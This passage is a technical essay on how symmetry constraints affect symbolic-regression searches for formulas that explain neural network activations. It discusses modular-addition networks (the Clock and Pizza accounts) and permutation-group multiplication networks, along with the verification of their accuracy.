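Removing variables reduces the choices at every leaf of the tree. A nine-node tree with two-argument operators has five leaves and four operators. If each operator is + or ×, there are 700,000 such trees over five variables and 7,168 over two. This is a reduction by a factor of (5/2)⁵, or about 98, and the factor grows with every additional leaf.

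*Dimension Reduction for Symbolic Regression* (2025) tests how useful this is in practice. Its method, like AI Feynman, looks for combinations of variables that can replace the individual variables. On a standard benchmark, these substitutions removed about half the variables in the formulas and raised the success rates of several quite different search programs.

Variables can also be removed without a symmetry. In *Vertical Symbolic Regression*, Jiang, Nasim and Xue (2023) vary one input while holding the others constant. If the true formula is x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ and only x₁ varies, the data follow C₁x₁ − C₂. Repeating the experiment with other fixed values changes C₁ and C₂, which shows that they are expressions in the remaining variables. They then let another variable vary as well and extend the formula. They prove that, for one class of formulas, this reduces the search from exponential to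 polynomial size. The method needs data from controlled experiments, which are easy to run on a network when the researcher can choose its inputs.

### Why periodicity helps without excluding functions

Periodicity excludes no function on the residues, so it does not shrink the search as measured by the orbit count, but it can still exclude most of the short formulas.

In a formula of the form cos(ωa), where a is a residue from 0 to 6, the frequency ω only needs to range from 0 to π, because higher frequencies give the same values on whole numbers as those in this range. Two of these cosines differ by at most about 0.012 on the residues if their frequencies are within roughly 0.0024 of each other. At that precision, about 650 formulas are distinguishable. Requiring the formula to be periodic with period p = 7 leaves only three, apart from the constant. This shrinks the search by nearly eight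 bits, and the reduction hardly depends on p because both counts grow in proportion to p.

The search can still express the excluded functions, but only with longer formulas. On the residues, cos(0.5a) is still a weighted sum of the seven periodic basis functions, but it generally needs all seven, each with its own fitted coefficient. A search with a length limit won't reach a formula that long. The constraint therefore reduces accidental matches only if the search also prefers short formulas. A search that can use all seven basis functions freely can fit any activation exactly, so a match is no evidence for the formula.

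### Savings in bits and false matches

Saving s bits divides the number of candidates by 2ˢ. If the test stays equally strict, the expected number of false matches falls by the same factor. The table below starts from the earlier example of a million candidates and a 12-bit test, which gave 244 false matches on average, and assumes that each reduction applies to the whole search.

| Constraint | Candidates before and after | Bits saved | False matches left |
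|---|---|---|---|
| Swap symmetry, seven-node functions | 73 and 9 | 3.0 | 30 |
| Two variables instead of five, nine-node trees | 700,000 and 7,168 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Periodicity, one cosine | about 650 and 3 | 7.8 | 1.1 |

For comparison, units saved 9.4 bits per term in the swinging-weight example and about 5.5 bits in PhySO's toy case, where they cut 268 expressions to 6. Periodicity resembles units because it saves bits again for each additional frequency in the formula. Swap symmetry applies to the formula as a whole.

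The row for swap symmetry probably overstates how much the constraint helps. The constraint removes asymmetric formulas. If the activation is symmetric, these resemble it less than wrong symmetric formulas do, so they were already less likely to match it by mistake.

A good choice of variables can also save bits by shortening the correct formula. Bartlett and colleagues use k·log₂ n bits to encode a formula's form, where k is the number of nodes and n the number of different symbols in it. In the Darcy flow test by Yang and colleagues, invariants shortened the right side of the equation from 22 nodes to eight, which reduces the encoding from about 73 bits to 21 if all constants count as one symbol. The program can then find the equation much sooner, but accidental matches become rarer only if the user also lowers the length limit, because otherwise the search still tries all the longer formulas.

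Fitted constants enlarge the search, which counteracts all these reductions. Of the 134,234 functions that Bartlett and colleagues found, 119,861 contain at least one fitted constant. A single constant with a thousand distinguishable values adds ten bits, more than any constraint in the table removes.

### How much data an exact invariance saves

A separate body of theory asks how much less data a learner needs if it knows an invariance in advance. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, answer this for kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts a value from similar training examples and penalises functions that vary too sharply. With n noisy examples, the part of the expected error that more data could remove shrinks in proportion to

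(σ² · V/n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, s measures how smooth the target function is, and V and d are the volume and dimension of the space of orbits.

A finite group divides V by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by |G|. For a function of a set of five items, each example is worth 120. A continuous group also reduces d:

d = dimension of the input space − dimension of the group + smallest stabiliser dimension.

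The stabiliser of a point is the set of transformations that leave it in place. The last term adds back the stabiliser's dimension, because these transformations have no effect on the point. For example, a sphere has two dimensions and its rotations have three, but a one-dimensional family of rotations leaves any given point fixed. So d = 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, which is right because rotations can carry any point of the sphere to any other.

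For m points in three-dimensional space, symmetry under rotations and shifts reduces the dimension from 3m to 3m − 6. With three points, the dimension falls from nine to three, one for each side length of the triangle they form. If s is 5, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 79 times as much data in nine dimensions and about 20 times as much in three.

These results require the target function to be exactly invariant and sufficiently smooth, and the inputs to fill a smooth, bounded space without edges. Under those conditions, Tahmasebi and Jegelka prove that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

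The full gain from a finite group also requires a lot of data. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, studied permutations of the coordinates of points on a sphere. They show that the share of polynomials of a given degree that are invariant approaches 1/|G| only as the degree increases. A learner with little data can estimate only low-degree polynomials, where this share is larger and the gain is smaller.

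A symmetric polynomial in five variables has one free coefficient instead of five at degree one, two instead of 15 at degree two, and three instead of 35 at degree three. Symmetry therefore reduces the number of coefficients by factors of 5, 7.5 and about 12, well below the limit of 120. Short formulas are often polynomials of low degree, so the reduction in a formula search is likely to be closer to these factors.

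Even a large gain can lower the error bound only slightly. If the target function on the sphere has a bounded slope but no further smoothness, the error bound of Bietti and colleagues falls as n^(−2/(d + 1)), where d is now the number of coordinates. With 21 coordinates, a symmetry equivalent to having a thousand times more data reduces the bound by a factor of only 1.9.

Other work finds different gains under different assumptions. *Invariant Kernels* (2025) summarises a result by Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari that the gain is dᵅ when the number of input coordinates, d, is very large, where α depends on the group. For cyclic shifts α is 1, so the gain is proportional to d. According to Bietti and colleagues, dᵅ can be much smaller than the size of the group in other cases. *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) studies two-layer networks without further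 assumptions about where the data lie, and proves only that the invariant networks are no more complex than the ordinary ones. Guaranteeing an improvement would require such assumptions. If every sampled pair had x = y, for example, knowing that the function is symmetric under swapping x and y would add nothing.

*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a ring of 100,000 states that rotations make equivalent. Merging them reduces the theoretical bound on the number of trial runs by a factor of up to 100,000. This is the most favourable case, in which there are as many rotations as states.

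Saving data is less useful for interpreting a network than for learning from experiments, because activations are easy to compute. Symmetry also makes some tests of a formula redundant. If an activation and a candidate formula are both exactly symmetric, a match at (2, 5) guarantees a match at (5, 2). Checking all 100,000 entries in the five-variable table therefore provides at most 2,002 independent tests of a symmetric formula.

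If the data include whole orbits, such as both (2, 5) and (5, 2), a strict test already rejects asymmetric formulas, because they give different values at points where the target value is the same. Imposing the symmetry then mainly saves computing time. The constraint adds the most evidence when the sample contains few complete orbits or when the accepted fits are loose.

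## Modular addition: what the symmetries determine and what they leave open

Researchers have published formulas for the logits and neurons of networks that add modulo a prime, so we can check how much a symmetry constraint would have helped to find them. Symmetry determines the form of the published logit formula in advance. It determines much less about the neurons, and one plausible constraint would have ruled out a formula that fits a real network very closely.

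### From 1,442,897 logits to 57 numbers

The best-known network uses the modulus p = 113. It computes a logit L(a, b, c) for every pair of inputs a and b and every possible answer c, for a total of 113³ = 1,442,897 logits.

Shifting a by s, b by t and c by s + t is a task symmetry. Suppose the logits are invariant under it:

L(a + s, b + t, c + s + t) = L(a, b, c) for all s and t.

Choosing s = −a and t = −b gives L(a, b, c) = L(0, 0, c − a − b). The logit therefore depends only on d = a + b − c, which is zero for the correct answer. Two independent shifts reduce three variables to one, just as three independent units reduced the pendulum's four quantities to one.

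Any function of the residue d is a weighted sum of a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines. Changing the signs of a, b and c together also preserves correct answers, and it turns d into −d. This leaves the cosines alone but reverses the sines, so an invariant formula can't contain sines. What remains is

L = α₀ + Σ αₖ·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), with k running from 1 to 56.

A search only has to find these 57 weights. The constant α₀ raises every logit equally, so it doesn't even affect the network's answer.

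Counting orbits gives the same numbers. Each row below also includes the symmetries of the rows above it:

| Symmetry imposed on the logits | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| None | 1,442,897 |
| Joint shifts, (a + s, b + s, c + 2s) | 12,769 |
| Independent shifts, (a + s, b + t, c + s + t) | 113 |
| Change of sign, (−a, −b, −c) | 57 |
| Multiplication by any nonzero m, (ma, mb, mc) | 2 |

Joint shifts alone allow the logit to depend on a − b as well as on a + b − c. Symmetry under multiplication is much more restrictive. Because the modulus, 113, is prime, any nonzero value of d = a + b − c can be multiplied by some m to give any other nonzero value, so all wrong answers must have the same logit. Only that shared logit and the correct answer's logit remain free.

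### The published formula for the logits

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 input pairs until it also answered nearly all the others correctly. They then approximated its logits by

Σ αₖ·cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.

With five fitted weights, this formula explains 95% of the variance. They call the result surprising because so few terms account for more than a million numbers. But if the logits are invariant under independent shifts and the change of sign, every formula for them is a weighted sum of cosines of a + b − c. A search restricted to formulas with these symmetries would have returned that form for any network, so the form alone is not evidence about this one.

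The quality of the fit is informative because the task doesn't force the logits to be invariant. All five cosines are invariant, so at least 95% of the variance must lie in the part of the logits that independent shifts leave unchanged.

The frequencies are more informative. If the variance were spread evenly over all 56 frequencies, five of them would explain only about 9%. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, so specifying the right set takes about 22 bits, plus more for the weights. A search could still get the frequencies or weights wrong, and an experiment can refute a formula that does.

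Nanda and colleagues ran such experiments, removing one frequency at a time from the logits and measuring the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Removing any of the five increased the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. They also trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. These used the frequencies {2, 9, 19, 31}, {40, 44, 53}, {31, 45, 49, 52} and {17, 32, 42, 51}. Removing a network's own frequencies raised its loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the loss of 4.7 from assigning all 113 answers the same probability.

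The symmetries don't determine how many frequencies a network needs, either. One is enough in principle, because cos(w₁₄d) equals 1 only at d = 0. But it is also 0.998 at d = 8, so the correct answer would score only slightly higher than that wrong one. At d = 8, cos(w₃₅d) is −0.990, and with equal weights all five cosines add up to only 1.4, compared with 5 at the correct answer.

The network uses only some of the frequencies, which breaks one of the task's symmetries. Doubling a, b and c preserves correct answers, but it turns frequency 14 into frequency 28, which the network doesn't use. Invariance under multiplication would require all 56 frequencies to have equal weight, so imposing every symmetry in the table would have ruled out the published formula.

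### Why a single neuron is not symmetric

The network's hidden layer has 512 ReLU neurons. For 433 of them, Nanda and colleagues could explain over 85% of the variance with a polynomial of degree two in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Such a polynomial has up to 13 free coefficients. Later work describes the weighted sum that enters each neuron more simply, which up to scale gives the activation

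h(a, b) = ReLU(cos(wa + u) + cos(wb + v)).

Here w is the neuron's frequency, and u and v are its phases, two constants that determine where the cosines peak.

Adding s to a and t to b changes the phases from u and v to u + ws and v + wt. This gives the activation of a different neuron with the same frequency. So h is not invariant under independent shifts, and neither is any other activation that varies with the input.

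One might instead require h to be invariant only under shifts that preserve the answer, which add s to a and subtract it from b. That would make h a function of a + b. But the sum inside the ReLU equals

2·cos(w(a − b)/2 + (u − v)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2 + (u + v)/2),

which also depends on a − b. This constraint would therefore reject the formula too.

The problem comes partly from the activation function. A neuron that applies a sine to the sum of its inputs can compute sin(w(a + b) + u), which does have this symmetry. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two sine neurons are enough to add any fixed number of residues exactly. If one neuron computes sin(w(a + b)) and the other computes cos(w(a + b)), then output weights of sin(wc) and cos(wc) give cos(w(a + b − c)).

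For ReLU neurons, the constraint has to apply to the whole layer. The layer is equivariant if shifting the inputs only rearranges the activations among the neurons. This requires a neuron for every pair of phases that a shift can produce, which means at least 113 neurons per frequency for joint shifts and 12,769 for independent ones. The published network has only 44 neurons with frequency 14, so its layer can only be approximately equivariant.

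The phases are fitted constants that change under the transformation, as fitted constants with units do, and they weaken the constraint in the same way. Any table of activations h(a, b), however irregular, can be made part of an exactly equivariant layer by adding a neuron for each of its shifted versions, so equivariance alone excludes no formula for a single neuron.

Equivariance excludes more when the layer has few dimensions. The shifted versions of an irregular table are generally linearly independent, so they can span as many as 12,769 dimensions. The shifted versions of cos(wa) + cos(wb) span only four, because they are all weighted sums of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). An equivariant layer with few dimensions must therefore use few frequencies.

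Equivariance also suggests a test for a proposed formula. If the formula is right for one neuron, it should fit the others of the same frequency with only the phases and scale adjusted. A formula that matches one neuron by accident is unlikely to fit 43 more.

For the logits, it is enough that the next layer can extract a pair of numbers close to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). A shift then rotates this pair. Nanda and colleagues found such a pair for each of the five frequencies, and these two functions explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance of the extracted numbers. The match isn't perfect. For k = 52, one of the numbers was

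60.5·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 65.5·sin(wa)·sin(wb).

Exact symmetry requires equal coefficients, but these differ, which adds −2.5·cos(w(a − b)) to the main term, 63·cos(w(a + b)). When the researchers kept only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the well-described neurons' activations, the loss fell by 77%, so the network's answers do not depend on the asymmetric parts.

### Clock and Pizza

Two networks can solve the task with different formulas. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Attention is the step in a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, normally with weights that depend on the input. One of their two main networks had standard attention. In the other, they kept all the attention weights equal, so the next layer received only the sum of the two inputs' vectors, apart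 from what reached it through a connection that bypasses attention.

Both networks learned to represent the residues as points on several circles, one for each frequency w, with residue a at the angle wa. According to Zhong and colleagues, the two networks used these points differently.

The network with standard attention used the Clock method, which adds the two angles, as one adds hours on a clock face. This requires multiplying coordinates, since cos(w(a + b)) equals cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb). The logit for a single frequency is

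cos(w(a + b − c)).

The network with constant attention used what they call the Pizza method. It takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on the same line, so the network can find the answer by locating the midpoint among thin slices. This requires absolute values instead of products, and ReLU neurons can compute these easily. The logit is

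|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the two points are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre, so it is hard to tell which slice the midpoint is in. After Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network's representation of the residues, the network answered only 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it reached 91.4%.

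The Pizza factor depends only on a − b, so it stays the same when a and b increase by the same amount but changes when they increase by different amounts. The Pizza formula is therefore symmetric under joint shifts but not independent ones, and a search that required symmetry under independent shifts would reject it.

Worse, a search with the stricter constraint would probably return the Clock formula instead, and its fit might pass a loose threshold. If logits follow the Pizza formula exactly, the best multiple of the Clock formula explains 8/π², or about 81%, of their variance. Zhong and colleagues compared both formulas with the actual logits of the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance, and the Clock formula explained 75.4% to 75.6%.

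Loosening the constraint has a price. For p = 113, joint shifts, the change of sign and swapping a with b together leave 57² = 3,249 free numbers, 57 times as many as before. A formula with a single frequency in a + b − c then has the form

G(a − b)·cos(w(a + b − c)),

where G can be any function that stays the same when a − b changes sign. In the Clock formula, G is constant. In the Pizza formula, it is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The constant-attention network also contained circles that produced logits close to a third formula, with G equal to −cos(w(a − b)). This G is largest for opposite points, where the Pizza factor is smallest. It explained over 97% of the variance when the researchers isolated those circles, although the finished network hardly depended on them.

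Swap symmetry partly explains the Pizza factor. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y that is symmetric in x and y equals cos((x − y)/2) times a function of x + y, so this factor is unsurprising in a network that adds the two vectors. The networks differ in whether later steps preserve it in the logits.

### The gradient test

Both formulas stay the same when a and b are swapped, so we cannot distinguish the two methods by swapping the inputs. Zhong and colleagues therefore looked at gradients. The inputs are only labels, but the vectors that represent them can vary continuously, so one can compare how a logit responds to a small change in the vector for a with how it responds to a small change in the vector for b.

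If the network uses only the sum of the vectors for a and b, the gradients of a logit with respect to the two vectors are identical. In the Clock method, the logit contains products of the two vectors' coordinates, so each gradient depends on the other input. For the logit of answer c, the gradient with respect to the vector for a points at the angle w(c − b), and the gradient with respect to the vector for b points at the angle w(c − a). The cosine of the angle between these gradients is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs of inputs.

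The test score is the average of this cosine over 100 random choices of a, b and c. The constant-attention network scored 99.37%, close to what the Pizza method predicts. The standard network scored 33.36%, which is far too low for a network that only adds the vectors, but also well above the zero that an ideal Clock would score.

A second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the correct answers' logits. It divides their typical variation among pairs with the same a − b by their variation over all pairs. The Pizza formula predicts a value near zero, since it gives all pairs with the same difference the same correct logit. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. The measure is harder to interpret for a Clock, because an ideal Clock gives every correct answer the same logit and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. A real Clock network's score therefore depends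 on how the network deviates from the formula.

By these measures, networks shifted from Pizza to Clock as Zhong and colleagues made attention depend more on the input, and wider networks shifted only when that dependence was stronger. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task represented the residues as clean circles. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which neither formula covers.

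### A ReLU layer as an integral

The Pizza formula must double an angle, since the midpoint gives w(a + b)/2 and the logit contains w(a + b). Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t; the two never differ by more than 0.17. In one network they examined, 44 neurons served a single frequency, and their weighted sum approximated a shifted cosine of 2t much more closely.

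*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) argues that earlier work left the ReLU layer unexplained. Nanda and colleagues did not show how the layer produces the required logits. Zhong and colleagues established its behaviour for networks without input-dependent attention by checking every input, which gives a complete description but one no shorter than the enumeration itself. The paper describes the layer as computing an integral numerically.

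The calculation is short if each neuron's two phases are equal. Let the neuron with phases u = v have the output weight cos(wc + 2u) for the answer c. If many neurons have phases spread evenly around the circle, their average contribution to the logit approximates

(1/2π)·∫ ReLU(cos(wa + u) + cos(wb + u))·cos(wc + 2u) du,

where u runs from 0 to 2π. The sum inside the ReLU equals 2·cos(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2 + u). The first factor doesn't depend on u, so only its absolute value affects the integral. The ReLU turns the second factor into a mixture of waves, and the output weight selects the wave that oscillates twice as u goes around the circle. The result is

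(2/3π)·|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Pizza formula. Each neuron supplies one sample of the integrand, like one of the rectangles that approximate the area under a curve. With 44 evenly spaced phases and equal scales, the sum would differ from the integral by about 0.3% of the wave's height at most. The phases of trained neurons are less regular, so their error is larger.

Now suppose that the two phases of each neuron vary independently, with the output weight cos(wc + u + v). Shifting a by s, b by t and c by s + t only changes the variables of integration, so the integral is unchanged for any s and t. With a single frequency, it must therefore be a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)), and calculating the integral gives the factor 4/(3π²).

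The integral is an average over a group of shifts, which are joint when the phases are equal and independent when the phases are independent. A layer of ReLU neurons can therefore produce the Clock formula without multiplying any coordinates, so even a perfect formula for the logits does not determine how the network computes them.

### Disagreement over the two methods

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that the two architectures use different methods. They group the neurons by frequency and examine each neuron's weighted sum of inputs before the ReLU.

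If every neuron in a group has equal phases, its weighted sum is

cos u·(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) − sin u·(sin(wa) + sin(wb)).

The whole group then depends on two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two points. Over all inputs, these fill a disc. If the phases vary independently, the group depends on four numbers, the coordinates of each point, and the inputs form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with one angle for a and one for b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that these are the only two possibilities, given neurons of this form and mild conditions on how training distributes the phases. The Clock method's circle, on which the position depends only on a + b, therefore cannot occur.

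They then tested the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group, and the inputs formed a disc. The supposed Clock looked nearly identical to the Pizza. Its neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which had been considered a distinguishing feature of a Pizza. Only one architecture produced a torus. It received the two vectors side by side instead of combined, and four dimensions each captured about a quarter of the variation.

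This is strong evidence that the weighted sums in the two networks have the same form, but it doesn't remove the differences in logits and gradients that Zhong and colleagues measured directly. If all five frequencies in the network studied by Nanda and colleagues had the full Pizza factor, five Clock cosines could explain at most about 81% of the variance, but they explained 95%. At least in that network, the logits depend on a − b much less than the Pizza formula predicts. A cautious search would therefore impose joint shifts and use the data to decide whether G is constant.

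*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats the two methods as one, at a more abstract level. It compares them to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. In the published Pizza network, neurons with frequency 15 that respond strongly to a also respond strongly to a + 4 and a − 4, because 59/15 is about 3.93. Such a group narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced residues, and several groups together identify it. Because this description covers both methods, it can't be used to choose the value of G for a search.

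### Where the phases and frequencies come from

The integrals above assume that the phases are evenly spread and that the output phase equals u + v. Theorists have since derived both properties from how networks train, usually for simpler networks than the transformers above.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that in trained two-layer networks, each neuron ends up with one frequency, its output phase becomes the sum of its input phases, and the frequencies and phases spread evenly across the neurons. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarise these results in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* and extend them to other groups, including those in which the order of the elements being combined matters. They analyse neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU, and they train on every input pair.

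When the order doesn't matter, as in modular addition, averaging over the phases cancels the unwanted terms. He and colleagues call what remains a "flawed indicator", since it gives the correct answer the largest logit without being a perfect yes-or-no signal. Equal phases show how a flaw can arise. With squared inputs, they give each frequency the logit

cos²(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½·cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼·cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼·cos(w(2b − c)).

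Adding all 56 frequencies with equal weights produces a peak at the correct answer, c = a + b, and peaks about half as high at c = 2a and c = 2b. The formula is exactly symmetric under joint shifts, so that symmetry cannot rule out these wrong peaks.

That derivation analyses the weights in terms of cosines and sines from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data instead. For a fixed a, the addition table pairs each b with b + a, which shifts the list of residues by a places. The waves of the 113 possible frequencies are the patterns that every such shift leaves unchanged except for a constant factor. Each frequency therefore grows separately while the weights are small, and the phases of the fastest-growing one come into alignment. The shift symmetry of the data thus leads training towards single-frequency neurons,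 although the network's design doesn't require them.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) explains the circles by arguing that the output weights first settle into a plane, where equal angles between the answers minimise the loss, and that the input vectors then align with those weights. A penalty on large weights makes this two-dimensional arrangement better than one that separates all the answers equally in many dimensions. But the analysis starts from output weights that already lie in a single plane. The network of Nanda and colleagues uses five frequencies, whose output weights span ten dimensions, so the theory as it stands does not explain that network's arrangement.

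Which frequencies appear depends largely on chance. He and colleagues prove that the frequency with an early lead in a neuron almost surely comes to dominate it, and that random starting weights make every frequency equally likely to lead. A wide enough layer should then contain all 56 frequencies in roughly equal numbers, which would restore the symmetry under multiplication. Wang and colleagues find that weight decay shrinks most neurons towards zero, and only those in which some frequency grows fast enough survive. This could explain why the trained transformers, which used weight decay, kept only three to five frequencies. The symmetries don't distinguish between the 56 frequencies, so a search has to identify the surviving ones from the network.

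## Formulas that respect the symmetry and are still wrong

A symmetry constraint removes asymmetric formulas but leaves every wrong formula that is symmetric. Such formulas can be hard to tell apart. For example, in 2023 and 2024, three teams gave three different explanations of networks trained to multiply the elements of a finite group, all drawing on the structure of the same group.

### Multiplying permutations

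A permutation x moves the item in slot i to slot x(i). The product xy applies y and then x, so it moves the item to slot x(y(i)). Unlike in modular addition, the order matters. The 120 permutations of five items form the group S₅. A network for this task receives x and y as bare labels and must choose the product z = xy from 120 possible answers, so there are 14,400 input pairs and 1,728,000 logits in total.

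The three teams worked mainly with S₅ and networks with one layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, then applies the ReLU. S₃, the six permutations of three items, is large enough to illustrate all three explanations.

### Matrices, cosets and permuted vectors

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the networks with representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). For S₃, we can place the three slots at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation then rotates or reflects the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes. On their account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them, and gives each answer z the logit

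tr(ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹)).

Here z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z, and tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the correct answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, whose trace is 2. For wrong answers in S₃, the trace is 0 or −1. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock formula.

Besides the trivial representation, S₅ has six irreducible representations, which can't be split into smaller ones. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the traces of just two of these six explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits. When the researchers used only these two traces as the logits, the test loss fell by 70%.

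Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no evidence that the neurons multiply matrices, except for the 1 × 1 matrices that record whether a permutation is odd or even. They explained the networks with cosets instead. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the permutations that keep the item in slot 1 in place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same element gives a coset. For example, the permutations that move the item in slot 1 to slot 3 form a coset of that subgroup.

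A neuron can detect this coset by giving each slot a value, for example t(1) = 1, t(2) = 0 and t(3) = −1, and computing

ReLU(t(x⁻¹(3)) − t(y(1))).

The slot y(1) is where y puts the item from slot 1, and x⁻¹(3) is the slot from which x moves an item to slot 3. If these slots are the same, xy moves the item from slot 1 to slot 3 and the neuron's activation is zero. When the activation is positive, the output weights lower the logits of all answers that move the item from slot 1 to slot 3. The ReLU also returns zero when the difference is negative, so the network needs other neurons with different values to cover those cases.

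To test this, Stander and colleagues tried all 156 subgroups of S₅ on each neuron and chose the one with the least variation in the neuron's inputs within its cosets. Choosing one of 156 subgroups takes only about seven bits, and for the vast majority of neurons the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined the two ideas. In the triangle example, suppose the vectors from the centre to the corners are b₁, b₂ and b₃. The matrix ρ(x) moves each bᵢ to the vector for slot x(i), so it only permutes the three vectors. Wu and colleagues use the name ρ-set for a set of vectors that a representation ρ permutes. They found one directly in the weights of a network trained on S₄, with four vectors pointing to the corners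 of a tetrahedron.

Each slot's value t(i) is then the inner product of bᵢ with some direction a. The network uses the same a for all neurons in the set and has neurons for every pair of vectors, which makes nine pairs for S₃. When we add up their contributions, the formula reduces to

logit of z = −½ · Σᵢ |t(x⁻¹(z(i))) − t(y(i))|,

apart from a constant and an overall scale. For each item, the formula compares the slot where y puts it with the slot it would have to occupy for x to complete the permutation z. The sum is zero for the correct answer and positive for all others, provided that the slots have different values.

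### What symmetry leaves undecided

On S₃ with the values 1, 0 and −1, the six possible answers to any question have the following logits:

| Answer z | Trace formula | Slots i where z(i) = x(y(i)) | ρ-set formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Two wrong answers | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| One wrong answer | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Two wrong answers | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The trace formula is the number of agreeing slots minus one. If the coset neurons work as clean on-off switches, the logit is also the number of agreeing slots, apart from a constant. In this idealised case, the first two accounts predict the same logits up to a constant, so no formula search that looks only at logits could distinguish them. Stander and colleagues argue more generally that the logits resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that xy and z share.

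The ρ-set formula gives different logits, but they are similar enough to cause confusion. In the example, the number of agreeing slots explains 80% of their variance.

All the formulas respect a symmetry of the task. If we multiply x on the left by g and y on the right by h, the correct answer changes from z to gzh, and the logit of the new answer equals the logit of the old one. For S₅, this symmetry reduces the 1,728,000 logits to 120 free numbers. Wu and colleagues found that trained networks approximately have this symmetry, although nothing in the architecture enforces it.

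The task has another symmetry, since replacing x with xh⁻¹ and y with hy leaves the product unchanged. Imposing this symmetry too leaves only seven free numbers for S₅, and every remaining formula is a weighted sum of traces. This excludes the ρ-set formula, which gives −1 to two of the wrong answers in the table and −2 to a third, although all three are equivalent under this symmetry. A search that imposes every task symmetry would therefore return a trace formula even for a network that computes the ρ-set formula exactly.

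For a single neuron, the three accounts are closely related. Wu and colleagues prove that a list of weights comes from a ρ-set in their sense exactly when it is constant on cosets and built from the entries of a single irreducible representation. Their account adds a description of how the neurons fit together. It also explains the finding by Chughtai and colleagues that networks learn one of two representations of S₅ with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set of the more frequently learned representation has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the other's has ten and needs 100.

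### Turning explanations into proofs

To decide between the accounts, Wu and colleagues asked how much each one helps to prove about a network's accuracy. They wrote a program, called a verifier, that works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network whose weights follow the formula exactly.
2. It computes the margin by which the idealised network's correct logit exceeds its largest wrong one.
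3. It computes an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

Because of symmetry, the idealised network has the same margin on every input pair, so in the second step the verifier only has to run it once. Brute force, which runs the real network on all 14,400 pairs, took 2.20 seconds on average, and the verifier took 0.75 seconds. The verifier's advantage grows with the size of the group, but these times don't include finding the explanation.

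For 45% of 100 networks trained on S₅, the ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The guarantee was near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 networks deviated from the formula. In some, the direction a varied between neurons, and others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%.

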